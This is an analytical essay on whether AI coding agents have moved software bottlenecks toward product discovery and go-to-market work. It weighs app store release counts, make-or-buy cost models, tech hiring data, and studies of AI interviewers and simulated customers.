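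Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, may be an early example of a firm without such a limit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

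Much of that evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers, so it may not apply to appointment software, where no benchmark can measure whether receptionists will like a feature. Even if agents did all of the dental firm's review and testing, the firm could still launch only ten features a quarter and would have to choose which ones.

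## Whether more new software means more software used

If slow coding were the only thing keeping people from the software they wanted, faster coding with agents would lead to both more releases and more use. The same would be true if the only other obstacles were review and testing, since released software has already passed both. But if ideas worth building or customers' attention are scarce, releases could double with hardly any change in use.

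App stores are a good place to check, because outsiders can see when each app first appeared and roughly how many people use it.

### New apps and their audiences

After finding that releases on GitHub grew far less than code, Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store (which offers browser extensions) and SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

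Stores keep removing apps, so a count based on today's catalog would miss many of the apps released in past months. The researchers therefore used repeated snapshots of the catalogs, weekly for the two phone stores. They left out apps from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, which often come preinstalled. For the apps that first appeared in a given month, they added up use over the next three months. They measured use by estimated installations for Google Play and Chrome, and by the number of ratings for Apple, which doesn't publish downloads.

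| | Apple App Store | Google Play | Chrome extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New apps a month, earlier | 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | about 42,000 (January 2025) | about 5,000 (2023) |
| New apps a month, spring 2026 | about 100,000 | about 60,000 | about 13,000 |
| Total use of each month's new apps | roughly flat | roughly flat | falling, as it was before agents |
| Definition of a tiny audience | under 10 ratings | under 100 downloads | under 10 downloads |
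| Share of new apps with a tiny audience | up from about 79% to 86% | up slightly | up from 18% to 31% |

The increase is clearest at Apple. The number of new apps on Google Play had been falling for years before it recovered a little, and Chrome's growth began in 2024, before agents were common. There was no acceleration on SourceForge.

Flat total use suggests that agents produced neither a few big hits nor thousands of niche apps with small but real audiences, since either would have raised the total. Small audiences do seem to have added up for books. Demirer and colleagues cite research on Amazon, where AI tripled the number of new titles.

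A third possibility is that people switched to apps that suit them better, which could leave total use unchanged. Demirer and colleagues argue that the growing share of apps with almost no audience rules this out, although in their introduction they say only that the evidence doesn't strongly support it. The weaker claim seems right, because the number of apps that find an audience can rise even as their share falls. Suppose the number of new apps doubled from 40,000 a month to 80,000 while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%. The number with at least ten ratings would still have risen from 8,400 to 11,200. Most of the extra apps would have gone nearly unnoticed, but a third more apps than before would have found some audience, and some of their users may well be better off.

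### Counts from analytics firms

Two analytics firms, Sensor Tower and Appfigures, publish their own counts of new apps in Apple's store. Sensor Tower's counts appeared in The Information and in *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. Appfigures' counts come from its article *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* and a report in Digital Today.

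| New apps in Apple's store | Sensor Tower | Appfigures |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, the peak | about 890,000 | over 1 million |
| Lowest year since | about 420,000 (2022) | 424,000 (2023) |
| 2025 | about 600,000, up 30% | 557,000, up 24% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 235,800, up 84% | up 80% |

The firms disagree about the size of the peak and the year of the low point, but they agree on the recent surge. Sensor Tower counted about 560,000 new apps in the first half of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier. At that pace, the 2026 total will exceed one million and break the record set in 2016, according to TechSpot (2026).

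The number of new apps had earlier fallen by about half, between 2016 and 2024, though coding surely didn't get harder in those years. Appfigures argues that categories filled up, new apps became harder to find, and developers decided they were unlikely to succeed. If so, something other than the difficulty of coding was already limiting how many apps people made. Appfigures also attributes part of the recovery to TikTok, where small developers learned to find users without paying for advertisements, and to subscriptions, which made small apps profitable. Coding agents may therefore explain only part of the surge.

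Sensor Tower estimates that app downloads rose only 3% in 2025, to 35.4 billion, and 2% in the first half of 2026, to 17.6 billion. But these totals include both old and new apps. If new apps made up 5% of downloads, doubling their downloads would raise the total by only 5%, so the cohort figures from Demirer and colleagues are a better test. MacStories' *App Store Chaos* also warns that Sensor Tower has no direct access to Apple's sales data and extrapolates from what it can collect.

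The newest figures are from autumn 2026, when Apple's finance chief, Kevan Parekh, described the App Store's financial performance from July to September as "similar to the prior year", according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Apple says mobile gaming headwinds held App Store performance flat* (2026). So the surge in new apps hasn't produced an obvious boom for the store. But Parekh also mentioned weak mobile gaming and changes to the store's business model in some countries, and either could have hidden a modest gain from new apps.

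### Weak products or scarce attention

Demirer and colleagues see two explanations for the flat use and can't tell them apart.

The new apps may not be very good. An agent can build an app that Apple accepts, but somebody still has to test it with real users, polish it and change it until people want it. Faster coding may also lead people to build apps that nobody would have bothered with when an app took six months. If low quality is the reason, the problem lies in product discovery, as Andrew Ng would expect.

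Or the apps may be as good as ever, but too many are competing for the same attention. Phillip Shoemaker, who ran the App Store until 2016, told The New York Times that it can't run out of shelf space. But only a few apps can appear at the top of its search results, and users have limited free time. Sensor Tower's *State of Mobile 2026* found that downloads and time spent held fairly constant in most of the biggest markets in 2025. If that time is fixed, a new app can only take it from other apps. This would be a distribution problem, closer to Rich Mironov's view that the market can absorb only so many new products.

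Trade coverage often assumes that new software goes unused because people have limited attention. Mobidictum's *Year of apps takeover?* reports that new releases grew 25% in 2025 and that few gained meaningful attention, and concludes that software is being released faster than the market can absorb it. But the releases could also have gained little attention because most of them were bad.

Total ratings can't show whether the additional apps are bad or are just competing with other good apps for the same users. Suppose 100 new apps get 5,000 ratings in total, and a year later 200 new apps get the same total. There might be 100 good apps with 50 ratings each and 100 bad ones with none, or 200 equally good apps with 25 each. The growing share of apps with almost no ratings looks more like the first case. However, store rankings tend to favor apps that are already popular, so crowding could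 also leave many decent apps with few or no ratings.

Individual cases are just as ambiguous. The New York Times article describes Marco Pérez, a software engineer in Chicago who had never made a mobile app. He spent about seven weeks on a news reader that got 1,300 downloads, then about a week on an app that turns photos into digital postage stamps, which got 20,000. The stamp app may have done better because it was a better idea or just because it was luckier in getting noticed.

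Other data could separate the two readings:

| What to measure | If products are weak | If attention is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Views of the average new app's store page | Hold up | Fall |
| Share of viewers who install it | Falls | Holds up |
| Share of installers still using it after a month | Falls | Holds up |
| Audience for new apps from developers who were already successful before agents | Holds up | Falls |

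The last comparison works only if those developers haven't become careless too. An experiment would be more convincing. An app store could pick new apps at random, show them prominently to some users, and check how many of those users kept them. If users kept the 2026 apps about as often as apps from 2023, the new apps' main problem would be getting noticed. If users deleted the new apps within a week, more marketing would waste money.

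Use may also grow with time. The data end in spring 2026, so most apps built with agents have had barely a year to attract users or to improve in response to complaints. If these apps are just slow to gain users, those released in 2025 should catch up with earlier ones over the next year or two.

### What app stores leave out

App store data mostly shows what consumers do, and many of the new developers may not be running a business. TechSpot claims that people with little or no coding experience are driving the surge, though it gives no figures. Someone who makes a chore chart app for their own family, and publishes it because publishing is easy, can succeed with three users. A thousand such apps would raise the share of apps with almost no ratings, but they would not be evidence about bottlenecks in software firms.

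Business software hardly appears in these numbers. The invented dental firm from earlier sections has 800 clinics as customers. If it offers a phone app, the app might collect fewer than ten ratings in three months even while the firm does very well. Established firms also tend to use faster coding to add features to existing products, and a count of new apps doesn't include those features.

Higher revenue also doesn't necessarily mean more use, because a firm can charge the same number of users more. Spending on apps other than games rose 14.6% in the second quarter of 2026, to $24.4 billion, while spending on games fell 4.5%, according to MacTrast's *Non-Gaming Apps Drove Mobile Spending Growth in Q2* (2026).

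But that growth doesn't mean new apps are earning well. Huxiu's *AI正在制造App过剩时代* (2026), a Chinese article based partly on charts from the investor a16z, reports that revenue from productivity apps in the United States roughly doubled, driven by general AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. It adds that these assistants are squeezing specialized tools such as Grammarly. If that is right, some new apps may have failed because people could get the same job done by asking a chatbot they already had, a reason neither reading covers well.

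### Customers who build their own tools

Some customers have an AI agent build the tool they would otherwise have bought. Such a tool might never appear in an app store, so people could be using much more new software than app store figures show. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) ask how common this has become among organizations and professional buyers.

They start from what economists call the make-or-buy decision. If monthly costs stay constant, their formulas for the cost over *T* months simplify to

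buying = *pT* + *I* + *A* + *S*

building = *B* + *V* + *M* + (*h* + *m*)*T* + *λF*.

For buying, *p* is the monthly price, *I* is the cost of connecting the product to other systems, *A* is the cost of administration, and *S* is the cost of being locked in to one vendor. For building, *B* is the cost of writing the software, *V* the cost of verifying it, *M* the cost of moving to it, *h* the cost of hosting, *m* the cost of maintenance, and *λF* the expected cost of failures. A customer should also allow for things that are hard to price, such as trust or control.

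The comparison covers only the functions the customer needs. A company that uses a professional image editor just to crop pictures and remove backgrounds can replace it with a tool that does those two things.

In this example with made-up prices, the dental firm charges $50 a month per clinic for text-message reminders, and a chain of 40 clinics considers building its own system. The table covers three years and leaves out the cost of the texts, which the chain would pay either way.

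| | Buying | Building by hand | Building with agents | Agents also halve maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $72,000 | | | |
| Integration, administration, lock-in | $8,000 | | | |
| Writing the software | | $60,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Verifying and moving over | | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Hosting and maintenance | | $64,800 | $64,800 | $37,800 |
| Expected failures | | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
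| Total | $80,000 | $154,800 | $100,800 | $73,800 |

Even if agents cut the cost of writing the software by 90%, the chain saves money by building its own only if they also make it cheaper to maintain. A single clinic, which pays $1,800 over the three years, almost certainly couldn't build the software for less, because the vendor spreads its development costs over 800 customers.

A customer that builds its own software skips most of the work of product discovery and go-to-market. The chain already knows its receptionists' problems, and nobody has to sell it the software. It still has to verify the code and keep it secure, which is mostly engineering work. Malo and colleagues describe a product team at the software company Lucid that evaluated commercial tools for researching sales accounts and then built its own. The team reported usage costs, code review, security work and uncertainty about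 who would maintain the tool.

The best evidence that such decisions are common is a McKinsey survey that Malo and colleagues cite, with 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026. Of the respondents, 32% reported that their organization had decided against buying a software product or feature because it could build the same thing with coding agents. That is a large share, but a company with hundreds of subscriptions would count even if it had passed up only one purchase. The survey didn't measure how much money vendors lost or whether anyone still uses the homemade tools.

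In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 77.3% of the 13,338 respondents who build software in-house said they build small scripts, and 63.0% said they build internal tools for their team. Only 18.6% said they were replacing paid vendors. Much of this software may do jobs that no one would have paid a vendor to do, in which case it adds to the software people use without reducing anyone's sales.

Market data show no sign of a broad move away from buying software. In the US national accounts, software that firms build for themselves fell from 14.0% of software investment in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025, while packaged software rose from 46.3% to 49.6%. But the accounts value in-house software by what firms pay the developers, so the figure doesn't change if the same staff build three times as much with agents. The series also stops in 2025, before the strongest agents came out.

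Malo and colleagues also looked at Homebrew, a tool that many programmers use to install software on Macs. Yearly installations of Postman, a commercial tool for developers, rose from 63,350 in 2019 to 139,258 in 2026, and those of the note-taking product Notion grew about tenfold. AppFlowy, a free alternative to Notion, had 2.4% as many installations as Notion. Bruno, a free alternative to Postman, reached 54% of Postman's total, but its developers started it before ChatGPT existed. Homebrew's counts wouldn't include a private tool, and an installation isn't a paid subscription.

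Replacements for established software are easier to start than they used to be. In autumn 2026 an open-source project called Craft published 12 applications meant to replace products such as Photoshop, Word and Excel, and grew to 2.6 million lines of code within 12 days. In its roadmaps, the project rates the applications at a median of 50% ready for real work. A business that depends on Excel wouldn't switch to a half-ready replacement, however quickly it was built.

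Malo and colleagues expect that a customer's believable threat to build its own software may push down vendors' prices before any customer leaves. In the last column of the invented example, building the reminders would cost the chain $6,200 less than the full $80,000 cost of buying them, which includes integration, administration and lock-in as well as the subscription. The dental firm would have to cut its price by about $4.30 a month per clinic to match that. It would then earn about 9% less from the chain, which would still count as a customer in every statistic above.

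## Whether firms are shifting hiring towards product and go-to-market

A firm that finds itself short of product managers or salespeople can hire more of them. Outsiders can't see where work is waiting inside most firms, but they can count job adverts and new hires. Those counts are an indirect test of where firms think their bottleneck is, though firms may be wrong.

### The predicted ratio

People usually state the prediction as a ratio of engineers to product managers. Most of the advice that Bring the Donuts' *The Ideal Ratio of Engineers to Product Managers* collected from Twitter recommended five to nine developers per product manager. The right number depends on the product. *Characteristics of great product managers* gives the example of Google, where the search infrastructure team had few or no product managers, while the mobile team had many despite employing far fewer engineers.

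In *AI-Native Software Development Needs Generalists*, Ng reports that some teams are cutting the number of engineers per product manager from about eight to as few as one. *Building Faster With AI* (Ng, 2025), a talk to start-up founders, describes a proposal by one of Ng's own teams to staff a project with one product manager and half an engineer. Ng had never heard engineers ask for twice as many product managers as engineers, and wasn't sure it was a good idea.

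A firm with 80 engineers and 10 product managers would have to hire 10 more product managers and no engineers to reach four engineers per product manager, or 70 more to reach one to one. It could also reach either ratio by losing engineers, but either way it would hire far more product managers per engineer than before. If many firms did this, the change would be easy to notice.

### Hires since 2019

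SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) compares hiring in a recent year with hiring in 2019 at 12 large technology firms, including Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, and at early-stage start-ups with well-known investors.

| Change in hiring since 2019 | 12 large firms | Early-stage start-ups |
|---|---|---|
| All roles | −25% | −4% |
| Engineers | −11% | +7% |
| Product managers | −39% | +2% |
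| Marketing | −36% | −18% |
| Design | −48% | −22% |
| Product manager hires per engineer hire (2019 = 1) | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Marketing hires per engineer hire (2019 = 1) | 0.72 | 0.77 |

The last two rows are calculated from the ones above. At the large firms, product manager hiring is at 61% of its 2019 level and engineer hiring is at 89%, so the number of product managers hired per engineer is about 69% of what it was in 2019 (0.61/0.89). A large firm that hired one product manager for every seven engineers in 2019 would now hire one for about every ten. Engineers' share of these firms' hires has risen from 46% to 55%. This shift towards engineers is the opposite of what Ng predicts. At start-ups, the balance between engineers and product managers has hardly changed.

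The makeup of the existing workforce has changed less than that of new hires. The large firms now have 22% more engineers per product manager than in 2019.

Some of this may have little to do with product discovery. The same firms have been cutting managers generally, and each engineering manager now supervises about 12 engineers, up from 10. SignalFire thinks firms are removing coordinators they hired when money was cheap, including product managers whose main job was to break work into tasks. A firm could cut those people and still badly want someone who knows what customers need. Mind the Product's *What the data tells us about tech and PM lay offs* (2026) gives this reading some support, reporting that US technology firms have cut product vice presidents by 38% since 2022 but senior product managers who manage no one by only 21%. Still, 21% is a large cut if these people do the work that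 is scarcest in the firm.

### Openings and hires since 2021

SignalFire is a venture capital firm that advises its portfolio companies on hiring. Lenny Rachitsky, who writes a newsletter for product managers and runs a job board, has roughly the opposite interest and conclusion.

*State of the product job market in early 2026* (Rachitsky, 2026) uses data from TrueUp, which tracks openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide. In March 2026 these companies had over 7,300 openings for product managers and over 67,000 for engineers, or about one to nine. The average technology company is therefore far from having one product manager per engineer, and is not hiring towards that ratio.

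The trend gives Ng more support. In its autumn update, *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reports that openings for product managers had grown 56% since the start of 2023, against 43% for engineers. The ratio of product manager openings to engineer openings therefore rose 9%, from roughly one for every ten to one for every nine. At that pace, it would take about 35 years to reach one for every four.

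Openings are also a poor measure of demand, because the count rises when jobs take longer to fill:

open jobs = hires per month × months each job stays open.

Since January 2024, engineering openings have risen 44%, while hires of engineers in the United States have fallen 17%. If the two figures covered the same firms, the average job would now stay open about 1.7 times as long (1.44/0.83). Rachitsky takes the gap as a sign that good people have become harder to find. For *Tech jobs market in 2026, part 3*, Orosz (2026) spoke to more than 50 hiring managers and job seekers and heard another explanation, which is that AI-written applications have swamped employers. One chief executive said he received about 1,000 a day, of which maybe two were relevant. Product managers also complain of "ghost positions", according to Mind the Product. Openings can therefore rise for years without any increase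 in product work.

Data on actual hires are better evidence. The autumn update includes figures from Live Data Technologies, which tracks job changes. Product managers rose from 16% of US hires in five core technology roles in 2021 to 21% now, and no other core role increased its share. This is the strongest support for Ng in the hiring data, although the share grew because product manager hiring held up better as hiring for the other roles fell. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, less than half the number in 2022, the peak year.

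### How the starting year changes the answer

SignalFire and Rachitsky can both be right. SignalFire's figures for product managers cover 12 giant companies and a set of start-ups, while Live Data Technologies covers US hiring much more broadly. SignalFire's comparison also starts in 2019, which Asher Bantock, its head of research, described in IT Brew's *‘AI code apocalypse’ hasn’t hit engineers as hard* as the last typical year before the pandemic. Live Data's comparison starts in 2021, during a hiring boom. If firms overhired engineers in the boom and then stopped, product managers' share of hires would rise even if firms valued product work no more than before.

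Small changes in the starting point also affect which role's openings appear to have grown more. In mid-2026, Mind the Product reported that openings for product managers were 75% above their low point and openings for engineers were 78% above theirs. Rachitsky measures from January 2023 and finds product managers ahead by 13 points.

Mind the Product also repeats a claim that the number of product managers has risen 145% since 2019, even after falling 28% from its 2022 peak. It attributes the 145% only to "surveys", and that figure is hard to reconcile with SignalFire's. If the number of product managers at the large firms had risen 145% while each came to support 22% more engineers, those firms would have about three times as many engineers as in 2019. Either the 145% describes a very different group of companies or it is wrong.

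A bigger problem is that coding agents were weak until 2025, and most of the fall in hiring came in the crash of early 2023. A comparison starting in 2025 would be better evidence of agents' effect than one starting in 2019, and Rachitsky's figures come closest to that. Engineering openings grew 29% in 2024, 15% in 2025 and only 2.5% in the latest year, and by November they were below their March level. Openings for product managers grew nearly 20% in the first three months of 2026, but Rachitsky put them 75% above their 2023 low in both March and November, so they have apparently stalled since the spring too.

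The openings data also provide little evidence about the small teams where Ng sees the biggest change. In TrueUp's *Product Manager Job Report* (2026), early-stage start-ups had only 314 of the 7,128 product manager openings in April, fewer than Amazon alone.

These figures come from an investor, a job board and companies that sell hiring data, not from official statistics. They rely on job titles that firms choose themselves.

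### What could explain the pattern

Even on the reading most favorable to Ng, firms have shifted only slightly toward hiring product managers, and the largest firms have shifted away from it. That could mean deciding what to build isn't the bottleneck. Other explanations would produce the same hiring numbers, but the explanations all differ in their other predictions.

| Explanation | What we should also see |
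|---|---|
| The starting year is misleading | The trend changes direction when the starting year changes |
| Engineers have taken over product work | Engineers spend more time with users, and firms compete for engineers who are good at it |
| AI lets each product manager do more | Each product manager makes more decisions, and engineers don't wait longer for them |
| Firms misjudge their own bottleneck | Engineers build more features that customers ignore, and firms that add product managers do better than those that don't |
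| Product work isn't the bottleneck | Adding engineers raises useful output, while adding product managers doesn't |

The first is at least partly true, as the figures above show. It explains why the sources disagree, but choosing a different year would not change the ratio from one in nine to one in one.

### Engineers who do product work

If engineers make the product decisions, as they do on the fastest teams Ng sees, a firm may hire few new product managers even if product work is its bottleneck. Suppose the dental firm has eight engineers and one product manager, and each engineer starts spending one day a week talking to clinics and choosing what to build. The firm now has the equivalent of 6.4 people working on engineering and 2.6 on product, a ratio of about 2.5 to one, but hiring surveys would still show eight engineers to one product manager.

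LinkedIn has gone furthest in making this official. It replaced its training program for new product managers with one that teaches coding, design and product management together, according to Lenny's Podcast's *Why LinkedIn is turning PMs into AI-powered "full stack builders"*. It also created a "Full Stack Builder" job title with its own career ladder, open to people from any function. The advert for the two-year program, *Associate Product Builder (APB)*, describes the role as a blend of product manager, designer and engineer. Tomer Cohen, the former product chief who introduced the system, told the podcast Supra Insider that applicants submit a working product instead of a résumé.

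Other firms are copying the idea with less preparation. Gothelf (2026), in *How to manage the inevitable mess of running a company*, describes two cousins, a designer at a company of about 100 people and a product manager at one of about 4,000. Both companies are merging design and product management into one job that takes an idea to production, and neither has worked out how to make this run smoothly. Gothelf also quotes Andrew Ambrosino of OpenAI, who thinks replacing product managers with builders is a terrible idea: "you can use Excel, but you cannot work on the finance team."

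PostHog, which makes analytics software for developers, tried to do without product managers entirely before coding agents existed. Its founder decided in 2020 never to hire one, so that engineers would have to deal with product problems themselves. Four years later, in PostHog's *Product management is broken. Engineers can fix it*, the founder admitted being partly wrong and said the company couldn't have shipped its eight or more products without product managers. PostHog kept much of the original idea, though, because its product managers don't control the engineers.

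If engineers are taking over product work, firms should be competing for those who do it well. There is a little evidence that they are. A technical lead at a Los Angeles start-up told Orosz that "product engineers" were hard to find and that "taste + trust" was the hardest thing to hire for. But another technical lead, who claimed to fit that description perfectly, was struggling to get noticed. These are only two remarks from an interview series, and data on how engineers spend their week would be stronger evidence.

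Merged roles also make the hiring data less reliable. If a firm renames its product managers "builders", they are no longer counted as product managers, even though their work is the same.

### Fewer product managers, more to decide

If AI makes product managers more productive, a firm needs fewer of them per engineer, but the required speedup is large. If agents double what each engineer builds, a product manager with 22% more engineers has about 2.4 times as much new software to decide on. Either AI has sped up those decisions by that much, engineers have taken over some of them, or each decision gets less thought. Hiring figures can't distinguish between these explanations, and giving each decision less thought would look like efficiency for quite a while.

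So firms may be hiring for the wrong stage. Bantock explains the demand for engineers by the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of something once it becomes more efficient to use. Bantock says a more productive engineer moves on to the next item in "an endless supply of backlog", and that this applies less to other functions. This reasonably explains why firms keep hiring engineers, but a firm with poor product discovery would also have a long backlog, full of ideas that aren't worth building. To find out whether firms are making this mistake, a researcher would have to compare similar firms that did and didn't add product managers, and follow their revenue or renewals for a year or two.

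Flat product hiring doesn't prove that firms decide what to build quickly, since a firm could also see that these decisions are slow and still not hire. Bring the Donuts argues that having too few product managers is usually better than having too many, because it forces hard choices and keeps engineers from being pulled in different directions. Two people may well take longer than one to decide what a product should be.

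The remaining explanation, which SignalFire itself favors, is that product work isn't what holds most firms back. SignalFire argues that the bottleneck has moved from writing code to reviewing it, so inexperienced engineers can slow a team down. Such a firm would want senior engineers who can judge an agent's work and would have little use for beginners. Hiring of new graduates has fallen by about 65% since 2019 at the large firms and 76% at the start-ups, far more than engineering hiring as a whole. This fits a review bottleneck, but agents also do many of the tasks that firms used to give beginners, which would reduce graduate hiring too.

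The hiring data are strong evidence against the prediction of one product manager per engineer, at least outside small teams. They are much weaker evidence about whether the bottleneck has shifted, because a firm can respond to a shortage of product decisions without hiring anyone with the title of product manager.

### Engineers who work with customers

Marketing hires have fallen at both the large firms and the start-ups. One would not expect this if firms were finishing features faster than their staff could explain them to customers. The growth is in technical jobs close to the customer. SignalFire finds that since ChatGPT launched in 2022, the share of engineering jobs held by sales engineers, who handle the technical side of a sale, has grown by about 11%, and the share held by forward-deployed engineers by 30%.

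Job adverts suggest a much larger shift. *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (Fore, 2026) cites data from the labor-market firm Lightcast showing that adverts for forward-deployed engineers between January and August 2026 were up more than 1,000% on the same months of 2025, while technology adverts as a whole rose 13%. LeadDev reports a 729% rise in adverts for the role for April, based on data from the job site Indeed.

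The elevenfold rise in adverts is far larger than the 30% rise in share, but the two figures cover different periods, and adverts react faster than employment does. The job was also rare, so a modest number of new adverts produces a large percentage increase. Some of the growth is probably relabeling, since firms have long employed consultants and solutions architects to do similar work. But a new title alone is less likely to raise pay, and the median advertised salary was over $188,000, compared with about $145,000 for ordinary software engineers, although some of that premium may be for AI skills.

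The largest AI companies are spending heavily on forward-deployed engineers. In May 2026, Gergely Orosz reported in *The Pulse* that Google Cloud was recruiting them into its go-to-market organization and had cut its hiring process from several weeks to as little as two days. He estimates that the Google job is about a quarter coding, half integration, and a quarter meetings and customer care. Investors put $4 billion into a separate OpenAI Deployment Company, which bought a consultancy with 150 such engineers. Anthropic announced a similar venture with Blackstone and other investors to install Claude in mid-sized companies.

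Demand for forward deployed engineers is the best hiring evidence for the go-to-market view, and it suggests that the slow step is adoption rather than messaging or sales training. But faster coding may not be the cause. In *Forward Deployed Engineers and the Future of AI Engineering*, Ng attributes the demand to the work of adapting a general AI model to one company's processes. Customers would need that help even if software took as long to write as it did in 2020. Ng also expects companies to hire many more AI engineers of their own, partly because an engineer sent by a vendor will tie them to that vendor's product.

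The AI companies' sales teams are ambiguous evidence for a similar reason. SignalFire looked at six of these companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found that sales, marketing and design make up about the same share of their staff as at the 12 large firms. They have the best coding agents and still need a normal-sized sales force, so agents haven't made selling unnecessary. But they began as research groups with little to sell, and would have had to build sales teams even without coding agents.

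It would be a clearer sign if firms whose products have nothing to do with AI rushed to hire forward-deployed engineers. Orosz expects such firms to want them too, because faster installation would help them win larger customers. If the dental firm started sending engineers to clinics because its ordinary features were going unused, that would be much better evidence that faster coding had moved the bottleneck to adoption.

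## Whether AI can speed up product and go-to-market work as well

Faster coding leaves product or go-to-market work as the bottleneck only if that work stays slow. With agents, the hypothetical dental firm could code 24 features a quarter and review 15, but it could do discovery for only 12 and launch 10. If AI also raised discovery and launch capacity by half, to 18 and 15, the firm could launch 15 features a quarter instead of 10. Review and launch would then both limit output to 15.

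Some people doubt that AI can also speed up product and go-to-market work. Elman (2026), a former LinkedIn product manager writing for the investor a16z, accepts in *Product Management is Still All About Telling Stories* that making things has become absurdly cheap but argues that the cost of judgment "hasn't changed at all." This is an opinion, but experiments now test parts of it. Most of them measure how well AI produces material such as ideas, summaries or advertisements, and few measure the steps where a firm has to wait for other people.

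### Work that waits on other people

How much AI shortens lead time depends heavily on how much of that time is work rather than waiting. Suppose the dental firm's staff spend half of its eight weeks of discovery, specification and launch working, and the other half waiting for clinics to reply or managers to approve a price. If AI makes their work five times faster but doesn't shorten the waits, the total falls from eight weeks to 4.8.

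| Stage | Staff work | Waiting | Total now | Total with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 1 week | 3 weeks | 4 weeks | 3.2 weeks |
| Specification | 1 week | none | 1 week | 0.2 weeks |
| Launch | 2 weeks | 1 week | 3 weeks | 1.4 weeks |
| All three | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 4.8 weeks |

The three stages together become only 1.7 times faster. Combined with faster coding, that still cuts the firm's lead time from 16 weeks to 8. But for the chain that takes a year to adopt a feature, the whole process shrinks only from 68 weeks to 60.

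Output could rise by more than that, because a product manager can start on a second feature while waiting for clinics to reply about the first. If each feature takes a fifth as much staff time, the same people could in principle do discovery for 60 features a quarter instead of 12. But at ten interviews per feature, they would need 600 interviews a quarter from 800 clinics, and many clinics would soon stop answering.

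### Interviewing customers

AI interviewers can shorten some of the wait for customer interviews, because customers can answer whenever it suits them. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) describes voice interviews that participants start from a link, without an appointment. It recommends using AI interviewers for short, focused, low-risk interviews, as a complement to human interviewers.

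The quality of AI interviews seems good enough for that. *Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) presents a free platform that can run thousands of text interviews within hours. Sociologists who read the transcripts judged the AI comparable to an average human expert limited to the same text chat. When 466 Americans discussed what gives their lives meaning, the AI elicited 142% more words than open text boxes did. But these people came from Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, and the dental firm can't recruit another thousand receptionists who use its software.

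*Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human interviewers. The researchers randomly assigned university students to one or the other, using the same chat window and questions, and analyzed 41 interviews. The AI asked more than twice as many questions in about the same time and collected roughly 65% more text. The study found no difference in how specific the answers were, but with so few students it could have missed a gap of up to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. Only students interviewed by the AI skipped questions. The AI malfunctioned on the first day, and the researchers discarded all four of its interviews from that day. They used a very small model, so a firm with a current one would probably do better.

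Even so, they had to recruit the students with flyers and posters, book them into time slots and give them a free lunch. If the dental firm's 100 prototype sessions with clinics took half an hour each, an AI interviewer would save the product manager 50 hours, but the receptionists would still have to spend a total of 50 hours taking part.

AI also helps analyze customer interviews. *Transforming the Voice of the Customer* (2025) describes a model that turns passages from interviews and reviews into short statements of what customers need. Analysts can cover far more text at lower cost, although they still do the interviews or collect the reviews themselves.

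### Simulated customers

If an AI could answer as customers would, a firm wouldn't have to wait for them. The best-known attempt is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024; revised November 2026). An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for two hours each, and the participants also completed surveys and behavioral experiments. Models then predicted each person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Because people don't always answer the same question the same way, the fair comparison for the models' accuracy is how often participants gave the same answer two weeks later.

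| What the model had to work with | Correct predictions | As a share of people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* gives the widely quoted figure of 85% for the 2024 version of this work. That figure is less impressive because a model reaches 76% from demographics alone. The interviews and surveys also didn't improve predictions of economic choices with real money at stake, which is discouraging for a firm that wants to know whether clinics will pay.

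Simulations have done worse on new questions. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of real people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then gave people and twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. On a scale where random answers score 0.63 and perfect ones 1, the twins scored 0.748, and models given only demographics scored 0.746. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged just 0.20.

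Peng and colleagues' results are probably the better guide for product managers, who mostly need answers to new questions. The twins' average answer to a question was about as far off as the average from ten real people would be. The dental firm could phone ten clinics in a day or two, and could phone 40 more to reduce the error. Adding more twins wouldn't correct a mistake they share.

The errors can be larger when a firm uses simulated customers to choose whom to target. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models only people's demographics and had them simulate answers about American attitudes and about values in 63 countries. The models exaggerated differences between groups two- to fourfold and would have led a team to target the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases. For example, political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence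 in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. Larger models did no better. These results may not apply to simulations built from long interviews, which Park and colleagues found to be less distorted.

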